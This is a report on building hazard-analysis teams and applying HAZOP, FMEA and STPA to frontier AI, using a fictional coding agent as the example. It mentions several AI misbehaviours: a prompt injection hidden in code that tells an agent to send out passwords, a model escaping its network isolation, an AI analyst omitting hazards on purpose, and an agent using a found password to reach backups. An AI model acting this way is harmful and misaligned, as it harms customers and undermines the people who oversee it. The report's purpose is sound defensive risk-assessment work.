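| Coverage | Hazards HAZOP found, divided by all the hazards of the kind it looks for that the experiment turned up | 89% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that HAZOP also found, divided by all hazards in those reports | 71% |

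Reliability fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted events that could lead to an accident and constant conditions that made one more likely. In one of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many omissions to the search procedure, which gets people thinking but doesn't tell them exactly where to look. For example, two teams can apply the prompt "more flow" to the same pipe and come up with different causes.

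A hazard that every analyst missed lowers validity but not reliability or coverage, because those two are measured only against the hazards that analysts found. Validity is also incomplete, because some of a system's hazards may never cause an accident during its lifetime.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, and judged which causes four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified. Overall, the methods would have identified 55% of the causes. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and only 33% for management and the flow of information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. These figures may be somewhat high, since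 it is easier to believe that a method would have found a cause once you know the cause.

Two multidisciplinary teams in a hospital study both missed the same common type of failure. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), the teams, from the same English hospital trust, each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The study compared their lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over the preceding three years. The teams had identified the type of failure behind 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the records, which neither team had listed. Capture-recapture would not have revealed this gap, because its formula uses only failures that appear on at least one list.

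Accident records often make hazard teams look worse than they are, because a company that knows about a hazard can prevent the accident. That does not explain the hospital result, since the incidents came before the analyses, but the sample is small and staff do not report every mistake. Checked against accidents, the teams in these three studies found 55% to 71% of hazards, compared with 85% to 89% when the defence contractors were checked against each other and HAZOP against other methods. The systems were too different to treat the gap as a measurement, but if teams and methods miss the same hazards, checking them against each other would give higher figures than checking them against accidents.

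### Whether mixed teams do better

People with different backgrounds should miss different hazards, so a mixed team ought to find more than a uniform one, but only if its members share what they know. The hazard studies above compared teams and methods but did not test mixed teams against uniform ones, so the best evidence on this point comes from psychologists' experiments with groups.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. No two members read the same good point, so the group together still had all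 eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned members that others in their group might have different information.

Discussion didn't correct the members' first impressions. In one version of the divided condition, the share of students who preferred A fell from 25% before the meeting to 20% afterwards. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to share more information if their members started out disagreeing about B and C, but those groups did no better.

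One reason is that a fact known to more members has more chances of being mentioned. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. If all four members know it, the chance that at least one brings it up is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. If only one member knows it, the chance is 30%. Facts that only a specialist knows, which are the reason for inviting one, are therefore the least likely to come up. Stasser and Titus also argue that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

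A hazard team has some advantages over these students, because it does not have to choose one option and a single member can get a hazard onto the worksheet by mentioning it. A maintenance technician who knows that crystals build up in the flow meter doesn't have to persuade a majority. But if the technician doesn't speak and nobody else in the room has cleaned a meter, nobody else will notice the omission.

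Later research suggests that the way a team runs its discussion affects its performance. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, and they shared more when the discussion had a set structure and the members cooperated. Groups with more varied members shared less, even though they have the most to gain from sharing. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports an experiment with three-person groups, in which discussing facts known to only one member improved the decision but discussing facts everyone already knew did not.

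HAZOP's guide words provide some of the structure that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found helpful. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues point out in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that the guide words can lead a team to the same accident by several routes, so the team has more than one chance to notice it. They add that the repetition is tedious and can make people less willing to suggest anything.

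It can also help if team members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When each member held clues that nobody else had, groups with members who knew each other were the most likely to name the right suspect. Groups made up entirely of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues.

Experiments on brainstorming give another reason not to rely on the meeting alone. Psychologists have compared groups that think aloud together with the same number of people who work alone and then combine their lists, counting each idea once. Those working alone usually produce more ideas in total. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, traced much of the loss to people having to wait while someone else speaks. These experiments mostly rewarded the number of ideas, but a hazard team also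 has to work out causes and consequences, which its members need to discuss.

### Working rules for a hazard team

Members should write down the hazards they can think of before the first meeting, without seeing each other's lists. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog summary of a 2004 research review, reports that people who try to recall the relevant facts beforehand are more likely to mention what only they know. The facilitator can then merge the lists and use the meeting to examine the entries and look for more. A radiotherapy team worked in a similar way when scoring failure modes, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. The facilitator sent out 34 failure modes for members to score alone, and for half of them the scores differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale. The team then met to settle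 the differences, and it also removed two failure modes and added four that the facilitator's list had missed.

In the meeting, the facilitator should tell everyone what each person is there to contribute, and put each question to the person most likely to have unusual knowledge before asking the rest of the group. For "less flow", the facilitator might ask the technician before the designer. Members who have never worked together should have some time to get to know each other first.

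A company that can afford a second team should choose people whose background differs from the first team's, even if they seem likely to find fewer hazards. The two teams should agree on how to word entries but otherwise work separately until both have finished. Someone from neither team should then match the entries on the two lists. If the teams have similar training, the company should treat the capture-recapture estimate as a minimum and not stop looking for hazards just because the lists match.

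Before closing the analysis, the team should compare its list of hazards with incident records and with analyses of similar systems. In the hospitals, a search of the incident database would have revealed the omitted doses. *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants* (Downes, 2008) reports that the chemical company FMC benefited substantially from comparing hazards across its sister plants. The team would do best to make these comparisons after members have made their own lists, so that past accidents don't limit what they look for.

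These comparisons work well only when there are full records of what each team considered. But some of the ten offshore companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed recorded only the items that led to action.

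## Who should sit on a frontier AI risk assessment team

A frontier AI risk assessment team needs the people who trained the model, those who test it and those who study its inner workings. Together they are the nearest equivalent to the designer of a chemical plant, who can tell a hazard team what each pipe is for and how much it can carry. Nobody can explain every part of a frontier AI model in this way, because its behaviour comes from training. The team also needs people whom a chemical company would seldom invite, such as specialists in terrorism, because customers and attackers can put the same model to almost any use.

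### People who train, test and study the model

Training engineers know what the model practised on and which behaviour earned a reward. Suppose the coding agent from the first section practised on computers that the company reset after every task. Whatever the agent deleted came back, so training never penalised a careless deletion. A training engineer would see the problem as soon as deletion came up, but the rest of the team might not know about the resets. Training engineers can also warn that a high test score is worthless because the test questions were in the model's training data. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic has raised this problem.

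Evaluation researchers design and run the tests, and they know how a test can make a model look safer than it is. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so a model could pass a test of single questions and still help with the scam over a whole conversation. An evaluation researcher would have a similar worry about the coding agent, because a one-hour test shows little about what it does on its fourth day.

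Interpretability researchers study the numerical activity inside a model to learn how it arrives at its answers. If the agent deletes a live database and its log reads "this looks like test data", an interpretability researcher could look for signs that the model had registered the data as live. If it had, clearer labels on live data would not solve the problem. These methods often give no clear answer, so the team should not rely on them alone.

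### Security engineers, subject experts and threat analysts

Security engineers deliberately try to make the agent misbehave. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker could, for example, hide a comment in a customer's code instructing any AI agent that reads it to send out the customer's passwords. A tester who gave the agent only ordinary jobs would never come across this problem. Security engineers also judge whether the barriers around a model will hold, which is a practical question because the model at OpenAI got past its network isolation in September 2026.

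Subject experts can tell whether a model's answers are correct and whether they would matter in practice. Anthropic recommends that they help design and validate tests, particularly for cases on the border between pass and fail. An automatic grader might pass an answer about chemicals because it contains a safety warning, but a chemist would notice that the instructions below the warning work. A database administrator can judge the harm from losing a database, knowing that some companies make backups every night but have never tested whether they can restore them.

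Threat analysts know who might misuse a model and what resources those people have. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind of attacker that companies must protect their models against, which is a good example of what such an analyst can contribute. The attacker is a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code also requires companies to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, so evaluation researchers need someone to tell them how skilled those people are before they can meet the requirement.

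Ziosi and colleagues consider the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools people give them. A company can instead ask the public. In 2023, OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas about catastrophic misuse and received hundreds of entries. Winning ideas included tampering with patients' medical doses and crashing planes by interfering with their radio frequencies. But about 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, which was already on OpenAI's list of dangers, so a company that holds such a contest still needs a threat analyst.

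### Deployment staff, human factors specialists and lawyers

Deployment and support staff know how customers really use a product, much as operators know how people run a plant. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that Cruise expanded its self-driving cars to San Francisco without training them enough on articulated buses. People who drove there for a living could have told the company about these buses. For the coding agent, a support engineer might know that many customers hand over an administrator's password because setting up a more limited one takes an afternoon.

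Human factors specialists study how people work with machines. Cummings described a case in which people could oversee autonomous vehicles but couldn't intervene to prevent a crash. David Bates of Harvard added that people may watch AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. If the coding agent's makers planned to have the customer approve every deletion, a human factors specialist would doubt that a customer who had approved 199 harmless requests in four days would read the 200th.

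Social scientists look at incentives inside organisations. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the same workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. Suppose an IT manager at one of the agent's customers gets a bonus for a year without incidents. The manager may quietly restore a lost database and never tell the AI company, which will then underestimate the risk.

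Lawyers know what the company will have to do after an accident. A company that has signed the EU Code must report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. For serious harm to property, it has 15 days. The lawyer would ask whose database the agent might destroy, because the loss of a water company's records could have to be reported much sooner than the loss of a shop's. The lawyer would also ask whether the agent's logs would survive long enough to show what happened. Lawyers may want softer wording in the worksheet in case a court reads it, so the facilitator should make clear that lawyers advise on legal duties and do not edit the findings.

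### People who speak for users and those affected

People affected by an AI system do not necessarily interact with it, as NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of roles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out. New York City, for example, set up a chatbot to explain the law to businesses. It gave wrong answers that put employees and renters at risk of having their rights violated, according to Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society, who spoke at the National Academies workshop. A shop owner testing the chatbot might have been satisfied, while an adviser to tenants could have spotted the errors. Complaints would not have revealed the problem quickly, because the people harmed first had to find out which law someone had broken.

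If a clinic uses the coding agent, the clinic's programmer is the user and its patients are among those affected. The programmer might consider the loss of a database minor if it can be restored in three days. Someone from a patients' organisation would ask about the person due for treatment on the second day, and the team might then raise its severity score. One representative cannot speak for every patient, so the company should also interview or survey a wider group. Where a system affects workers, Nguyen suggests consulting unions, professional organisations and workers' rights groups.

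### The facilitator and the recorder

A system safety engineer from outside the project is the best choice of facilitator. Most of the other members know one part of the problem well. The safety engineer has experience of accidents in which every part worked as intended but the combination failed, and can ask how the members' areas interact.

The facilitator also has to deal with differences in status, which can be large in an AI company. Melissa Valentine of Stanford told the National Academies workshop about data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on an interdisciplinary team, and had to compromise on practices they thought important. In a meeting about the coding agent, the facilitator might therefore ask the support engineer about passwords before the head of training gives an opinion.

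The recorder should also note in each worksheet entry which version of the model was assessed, which tools it had and which safeguards were on. This task barely arises in a chemical plant, but the same AI model can exist in many versions, with different tools and safeguards, and a finding about one version may be wrong for another. Good records also make it harder to present only flattering results. The EU Code requires companies' reports to the EU's AI Office to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a company can draw a random sample only if someone has kept all the inputs and outputs from that test.

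### A roster for the coding agent

The fictional company could use a core group of seven people who attend every session, and eight specialists who attend when their subject comes up.

| Seat | Attends | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| System safety engineer (facilitator) | Always | What could go wrong between the parts that each member knows? |
| Junior engineer (recorder) | Always | Which version of the agent does each finding concern? |
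| Training engineer | Always | Did training ever penalise a careless deletion? |
| Evaluation researcher | Always | How often does the agent mistake live data for test data? |
| Security engineer | Always | What could the agent reach with the passwords it finds? |
| Support engineer | Always | Which passwords do customers give it? |
| Database administrator from a customer | Always | How often do backups fail when someone needs them? |
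| Interpretability researcher | On call | Does the agent register that data is live before deleting it? |
| Human factors specialist | On call | Will customers read the agent's requests for approval? |
| Threat analyst | On call | Who would want to hijack the agent, and with what resources? |
| Specialist in cyberattacks | On call | Could the agent break into a well-defended network? |
| Biologist | On call | Could a programming job give real help with a biological weapon? |
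| Chemist | On call | Could it do so with a chemical weapon? |
| Lawyer | On call | Which losses would the company have to report, and how fast? |
| Representative of a patients' organisation | On call | What happens to patients while a clinic's data is missing? |

The core group covers every step that leads to a lost database. The evaluation researcher can estimate how often the agent makes the mistake, the security and support engineers can estimate how often it has the password, and the database administrator can estimate how often there is no usable backup. A smaller core group would have to guess how often one of these steps happens.

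Having all 15 people at every session would take up more of their time and would probably work less well. If the analysis takes 16 two-hour sessions, full attendance would take 480 person-hours, and each person could speak for an average of eight minutes a session. If each specialist attends only two sessions, the total falls to 256 person-hours. With one specialist at a time, each session has eight people, who can speak for an average of 15 minutes each. Eight is one more than the usual maximum in the older HAZOP standard, but the facilitator and the recorder identify few hazards themselves.

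Feltoe's objection that specialists on call only answer questions other people think of applies here too. Before the first session, all 15 should therefore write down the hazards they can think of, and the facilitator should put every entry on the agenda. The biologist can then help set the agenda while attending few meetings.

This roster is for assessing one product. A company that assesses a whole model needs several core groups with different members, and someone to compare their findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, the model's safety as an agent and its alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intended. A start-up with 20 staff could have one person do both the security and support jobs, but should still bring in a facilitator from outside the project.

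### Scarce experts and secret knowledge

Few people understand both chemical weapons and AI models. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review urges Anthropic to recruit more experts and warns that tests that need a lot of expert time may become impractical as models improve faster.

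Three experts can easily miss a danger. Suppose 30% of qualified chemists would notice a particular danger in a model's answers. If a company picks three at random and they work separately, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.7^3$, or 34%. With ten chemists, it is about 3%. A company that can't find ten should spend its experts' time on borderline answers and on a random sample of those that the automatic grader passed. Under the EU Code, a company that starts looking early for outside evaluators and still cannot appoint qualified ones may proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

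The need for security clearance further reduces the supply of qualified people. Governments classify some knowledge about weapons, and a company's best biologist may be a foreign citizen who cannot get clearance. The Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among the test methods a company can use. Such an evaluation might test whether the model can help with a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as the classified one. People without clearance can run the test, but judging how good a substitute it is requires clearance.

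Some knowledge is too dangerous to share with the whole team even if no law protects it. If the model corrects a crucial mistake in a recipe for a weapon, the biologist shouldn't read the correction aloud or put it in the worksheet. A smaller group of two biologists, the threat analyst and the evaluation researcher can examine the answer and keep its own locked record. These four would then tell the core group which step became easier, by how much and how sure they are of this.

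The drawback of a closed group is that nobody outside it can check its conclusion. Groups tend to overlook what only one member knows, as Stasser and Titus found in their study of students, and a closed group makes this problem worse. If the two biologists write their judgements separately, the core group can at least check whether they agree without seeing the recipe.

### Developers who judge their own work

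In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of it automating research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the evidence. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

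It made sense to survey Anthropic employees, because they know as well as anyone what the company's junior researchers do. But their employer wanted to release the model, and some of them may have helped build it. They might also underrate a model that could one day replace them. Surveying 160 employees instead of 16 would make the result more precise but wouldn't remove these biases.

A better approach would be to have the staff list what a junior researcher did last month, have the model attempt the same tasks, and let people from outside the project grade the results without knowing which were the model's. This would use what only the staff know without making them the judges. For the coding agent, the training engineer should explain how training worked and suggest hazards, but shouldn't score them or decide to close them. Similarly, NIST writes in its list of roles that the people who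 verify and validate a system should "ideally" be different from those who test it.

### What the EU and NIST require of a team

The EU Code helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and signing it is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Companies that sign must have evaluation teams that "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". The purpose is "a holistic and multi-disciplinary understanding". The Code gives three "indicative qualifications":

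- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed a test method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The company must also give the team enough access to the model, and enough information, computing power, engineering support and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

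NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is also voluntary and applies to all AI systems. Its section on teams, which appears with commentary in NIST's *Map*, covers the people who establish what a system is for and where people will use it. They should "reflect demographic diversity and broad domain and user experience expertise", and the organisation should document their participation. The commentary suggests bringing in law, sociology, psychology, anthropology, public policy, systems design and engineering. It also says the team needs the resources and independence to ask critical questions.

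| | EU Code | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Testing a model | Establishing a system's purpose and setting |
| Disciplines | Depend on the risk, none named | Seven suggested |
| Qualifications | Three examples | None |
| Number of people | "Adequate staffing" | None given |
| Users and affected people | Interviews and surveys are optional | "User experience expertise" and "lived experiences" |
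| Facilitator | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The EU Code and NIST's list both leave a company a lot of freedom. Under the Code, three virologists with PhDs and a good programmer could probably test a model for biological risks, even if none of them knew anything about terrorists or had recently worked in a laboratory. The requirement also covers only the people who run the tests. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate", so a company has to decide how many people are enough. NIST's list would bring in a wider range of people, but a company could follow it with a team whose members have no experience of the risk in question. It works better to use the two together, choosing the roles from NIST's list and the people for them by the Code's qualifications.

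NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may soon change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The phrase about demographic diversity seems likely to go, but the instruction gives no reason to drop the requirement for broad expertise.

### Whether an AI system can fill a seat

Since experts are scarce, companies will be tempted to give some of the experts' work to AI. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a study for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to produce a HAZOP of a portable water production system. They split the work into several prompts, had the model reason step by step and gave it examples to follow. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues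 present the model as an aid to early hazard identification and warn that parts of the process still call for caution. Their study covers a single system, so it can't show how well the approach would work on others.

Other research suggests that AI can produce a long list of hazards cheaply but that many entries will be wrong. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* compared four models with a reference analysis. It found that only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid in meaning, although all four models scored above 86% for similarity to the reference. An AI-written worksheet can therefore closely resemble a good one and still be mostly wrong. One model, Gemini, produced about 34 scenarios per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, someone would have to separate the 13 good ones from the other 21. Another model cost about one cent per worksheet,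 so nearly all the expense would be in the checking. The models also proposed far more procedural safeguards, such as telling people to be careful, than physical ones.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two other kinds of analysis on their own, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis, and found weaknesses in both models' work. Newer models may do better. But better prompts did not completely solve the problem in a trial of a tool called HAZOP.AI, reported in The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*. Although the results improved dramatically over a week of adjustments, the tool still sometimes suggested failures that were not credible or drew conclusions that the information didn't support.

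Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, keeps engineers in charge when it uses a language model to identify hazards. Its Hazard Identification Tool limits the model to set tasks, requires output in a standard format and has people check the work at fixed points. The institute objects to simply asking a model to list hazards because reviewers cannot easily trace the answers back to the inputs.

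A further problem in frontier AI assessment is that an AI analyst may have the same blind spots as the model under review. Suppose the company uses AI to read the coding agent's logs and flag wrongful deletions. With 200,000 runs a year and one mistake in 500, the agent makes 400 mistakes a year. A model that misses one in ten of them, for reasons unrelated to why the agent made them, would let 40 through. A copy of the agent might misread the same data in the same way and miss eight in ten, letting 320 through. This is a more extreme form of the problem with two similar teams, because a copy is more like the original than any two engineers are like each other.

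AI graders can also favour models from their own developer, according to Anthropic's guidance as Kumari reports it. Their judgement about safety is limited too. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, and the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time.

An AI model working as an analyst might even hide hazards deliberately. Anthropic regards serious harm as highly plausible if AI models routinely do significant technical work with very little human oversight. The likelihood of harm would depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them. A hazard analysis would be an attractive target for a model with dangerous goals, because it could easily leave one line out of a long worksheet and people would struggle to notice the omission.

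An AI system should therefore not fill a seat on the roster. It can't tell the team what customers do with their passwords unless someone has written it down, and nobody can hold it responsible for a missed hazard. It can still suggest more hazards after the members have written their own lists. The company should use a model from another developer where it can, although models trained on much the same text may still miss some of the same hazards. The recorder should mark which hazards the AI suggested, so that after a few analyses the company can see how many valid ones the members had missed, and whether they were worth the hours spent checking the rest.

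## Analysing a system whose failure modes cannot be listed

HAZOP and FMEA both begin with a list of the sections of a design or the parts of a product, which somebody can write before the first meeting. To write the list and work through it, a team needs parts with known functions, a written design intent, a limited range of uses and a record of past failures. A chemical plant has all of these, but a learned system lacks them or has them only in a weak form.

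### What HAZOP and FMEA take for granted

Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail by dividing it into generators, lines and transformers and combining the failure rates of these parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern AI models don't divide up this way, despite the efforts of interpretability researchers. Nobody can identify the part of the coding agent that tells live data from test data, so an FMEA of the agent has no row for it. The team could enter the whole model as one part with the failure mode "gives a wrong answer", but they would learn nothing new from doing so.

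The design intent is also harder to define for the coding agent than for a feed line. "More" has a clear meaning when a line should deliver 10 litres a minute, but not when an agent should do what the customer wants without causing harm. The agent can also do damage while following its instructions. If a customer tells it to delete every database with "test" in its name, it could delete one that went live a year ago. In Hazards Forum's *AI workshop*, an account of a meeting at the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Rajiv Murali of the engineering company Thales says that the intended function of an autonomous system can create hazards without any failure mode.

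The feed line has one use, while the agent accepts any programming job. If the agent can choose among 100 commands at each step, there are $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, possible sequences of ten commands, and a five-day run contains far more than ten. A plant also has countless possible states, but it usually behaves much the same in similar ones. A reactor that copes with 14 litres a minute will cope with 13.9, so one guide word covers a range of flows. With AI models, however, small changes in the wording of a prompt can change test results, as Ziosi and colleagues note, so a test on one request may be a poor guide to how the model handles a similar one. Other companies also build frontier models into their own products, and there is no standard way to list who depends on what. Hazards are therefore easy to miss where one company's product meets another's.

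There are few records of past failures. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the cases that got the most attention rather than the most common or most serious ones. Many safeguards are also too new to have a record. Existing records go out of date when a company retrains a model or releases a new one. An AI system may also fail in a way its designers never considered, such as by finding a new way to meet its stated objective without doing what they wanted. Wisakanto and colleagues compare analysing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

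AI companies mostly work without a list of failure modes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that their safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Such discussions can produce good ideas, but nobody can check which hazards they left out.

A better starting point is the system around the model, because people designed almost all of it. They chose which passwords the agent can use, what happens before a deletion goes through and who approves a new version. The agent might issue a command to delete a database for any number of reasons, but the command can reach the database by only a few routes, and a team can list those.

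### How STPA works

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from unacceptable losses and work out how control over a system could become inadequate. The method is based on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the early 2000s. According to this theory, accidents happen because the controls that should keep a system safe fail to do so, which is possible even if no part breaks.

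In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google's engineers give the example of a company program that reduces the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, the program received a figure for a critical service's usage that was much too low. It calculated a new quota from that figure as intended, so an engineer checking the program for faults would have found none. Google had added a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in if a cut was wrong, but nobody received notice of the pending cut, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect.

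An STPA has four stages:

1. The analysts write down the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. They take each command and work out how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out why that might happen. Each explanation is called a loss scenario.

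In this method, a "controller" is anything that gives commands, such as a manager, a customer or a program. The STPA handbook defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. This is close to the definition in the first section, but the worst-case condition matters in practice. An STPA analyst assumes that the coding agent's customer has no usable backup, whereas in the earlier estimate only one customer in ten had none.

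### An STPA of the coding agent's release

Suppose 300 trial customers already use version 1 of the coding agent, and a committee of managers has to decide whether to release version 2. Both versions have the copying safeguard, which should save a copy of a database before any deletion goes through.

In the first stage, the analysts choose one loss, one hazard and one constraint:

- **Loss:** a customer permanently loses a live database.
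- **Hazard:** the agent can delete a live database of which the company holds no usable copy.
- **Constraint:** the agent must not be able to delete a live database unless the company holds a copy that it can restore.

The constraint restates the hazard as something that must not happen. It doesn't specify why the agent might delete anything, so it applies equally whether the cause is an honest mistake, an attacker's hidden instruction or something nobody has thought of.

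For the second stage, a small control diagram can be written as a table.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release committee | Deployment engineers | Approve a version; refuse a version | Assessment team's report |
| Deployment engineers | Agent and copying safeguard | Install a version; switch the safeguard on or off | Error logs; share of copies that succeeded |
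| Customer | Agent | Set a job; hand over passwords; stop a run | Agent's progress messages |
| Agent | Customer's databases, through the safeguard | Read; write; delete | Contents and names of the databases |

Analysts should pay particular attention to the last column, because Google's engineers have found that people often understand the feedback from a system less well than the commands sent to it, though both matter equally for safety.

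In the third stage, the analysts take one command, "approve version 2", and go through the four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Unsafe form | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Version 2 can work with limited passwords and version 1 cannot. The committee refuses version 2, so trial customers keep giving version 1 an administrator's password. |
| Given wrongly | The committee approves version 2 although the safeguard cannot copy large databases. |
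| Given at the wrong time | The committee approves version 2 before the five-day tests have finished. |
| In force for the wrong duration | The approval still applies after engineers replace the model inside version 2. |

A committee that discussed only whether version 2 was safe to release would probably miss the first of these cases, because refusing a release seems cautious. At this stage the analysts don't ask how likely each case is or whether a safeguard already covers it.

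In the fourth stage, they ask why the committee might approve version 2 although the safeguard cannot copy large databases. Google's engineers look for explanations in four places. The controller may decide badly, it may have wrong information or none, its command may never arrive, or whatever receives the command may not carry it out properly. Here the analysts look at the information and find this scenario:

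The safeguard records a success when a copy starts. Large databases take so long to copy that the process stops halfway, but the log still shows a success. The deployment engineers give the assessment team a success rate of 99.9%, the team puts it in its report, and the committee approves the release.

Without the safeguard, the company expected to lose four databases a year, against a tolerance of one. With a safeguard that works 99.9% of the time, it would expect to lose 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years. But if 40% of the databases at risk are too large to copy, the real figure is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 a year, which is above the tolerance. This error arose even though nobody lied and the committee followed its own rules. The remedy is to require the safeguard to test whether it can restore a copy before it allows the deletion.

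A HAZOP team might have found the same fault by examining the safeguard. But it would have had less reason to trace the wrong number from the log to the report to the committee, because those steps don't appear on an engineering drawing. Mylius applies the same four stages to an AI company's protections against a research agent stealing its code, and identifies technical, human and organisational causes.

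### What STPA costs and how well it works

Mylius reports that two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, using STPA to analyse the reliability of one of the company's services. They found defects, and Google would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis at the start. That is a good result for less than a year of one engineer's work. But the estimate is Google's own, made in hindsight, and we can't tell from it whether the engineers would have found the same defects with another method.

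Google has continued to use STPA. Its engineers say that later analyses of some of its most complex systems took weeks of an engineer's time each and turned up hundreds of scenarios. USENIX's *STPA for Software Systems* reports that one engineer has used STPA and related methods for five years. Engineers under pressure to ship software have little reason to keep using a method that finds nothing, although companies do sometimes persist with poor methods.

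*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a smaller analysis, of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for four months, which came to about 50 hours of work. The presenters call the result accurate but "not exhaustive". That is more believable than the claim by Google engineers, in slides from a 2025 USENIX conference, that STPA produces a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss.

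STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other methods. Koessler and Schuett report that this is disputed, and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones. If so, STPA is still a good second analysis after a HAZOP, because it is more likely than another HAZOP to find causes that the first one missed.

### Objections to STPA

STPA gives no probabilities. The analysts of the coding agent learned that the safeguard might fail on large databases, but they needed another source for the 40% figure. Mylius replies that data on frontier AI risks are sparse and that expert judgement may be the best available basis for assessing them. This justifies using STPA to find hazards, but to compare a risk with its tolerance, a company still has to estimate how likely the important scenarios are, using the expert-judgement methods described in a later section.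 STPA makes this easier by identifying specific questions that someone can answer, such as how many customers' databases are too large to copy.

The results also depend on the analysts' diagram. If they leave out a controller, they will miss every unsafe command it could give. The table above omits the customer's IT department, which decides what an administrator's password can open. A HAZOP depends on its drawings in the same way, but engineers usually have those already, whereas analysts have to draw the STPA diagram themselves. Other people can check the diagram, though. A support engineer could see from the table that the IT department is missing, which is much easier than noticing what a workshop failed to discuss.

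An AI agent makes this problem worse because it may find a route that isn't on the analysts' diagram. For example, it might find a password in an old file and use it to open the system that stores the safeguard's copies. The analysts should draw a line from the agent to everything it could reach, including systems it has no reason to use. They also need people to try to make the agent misbehave, because the analysts will leave out any route they all believe is closed.

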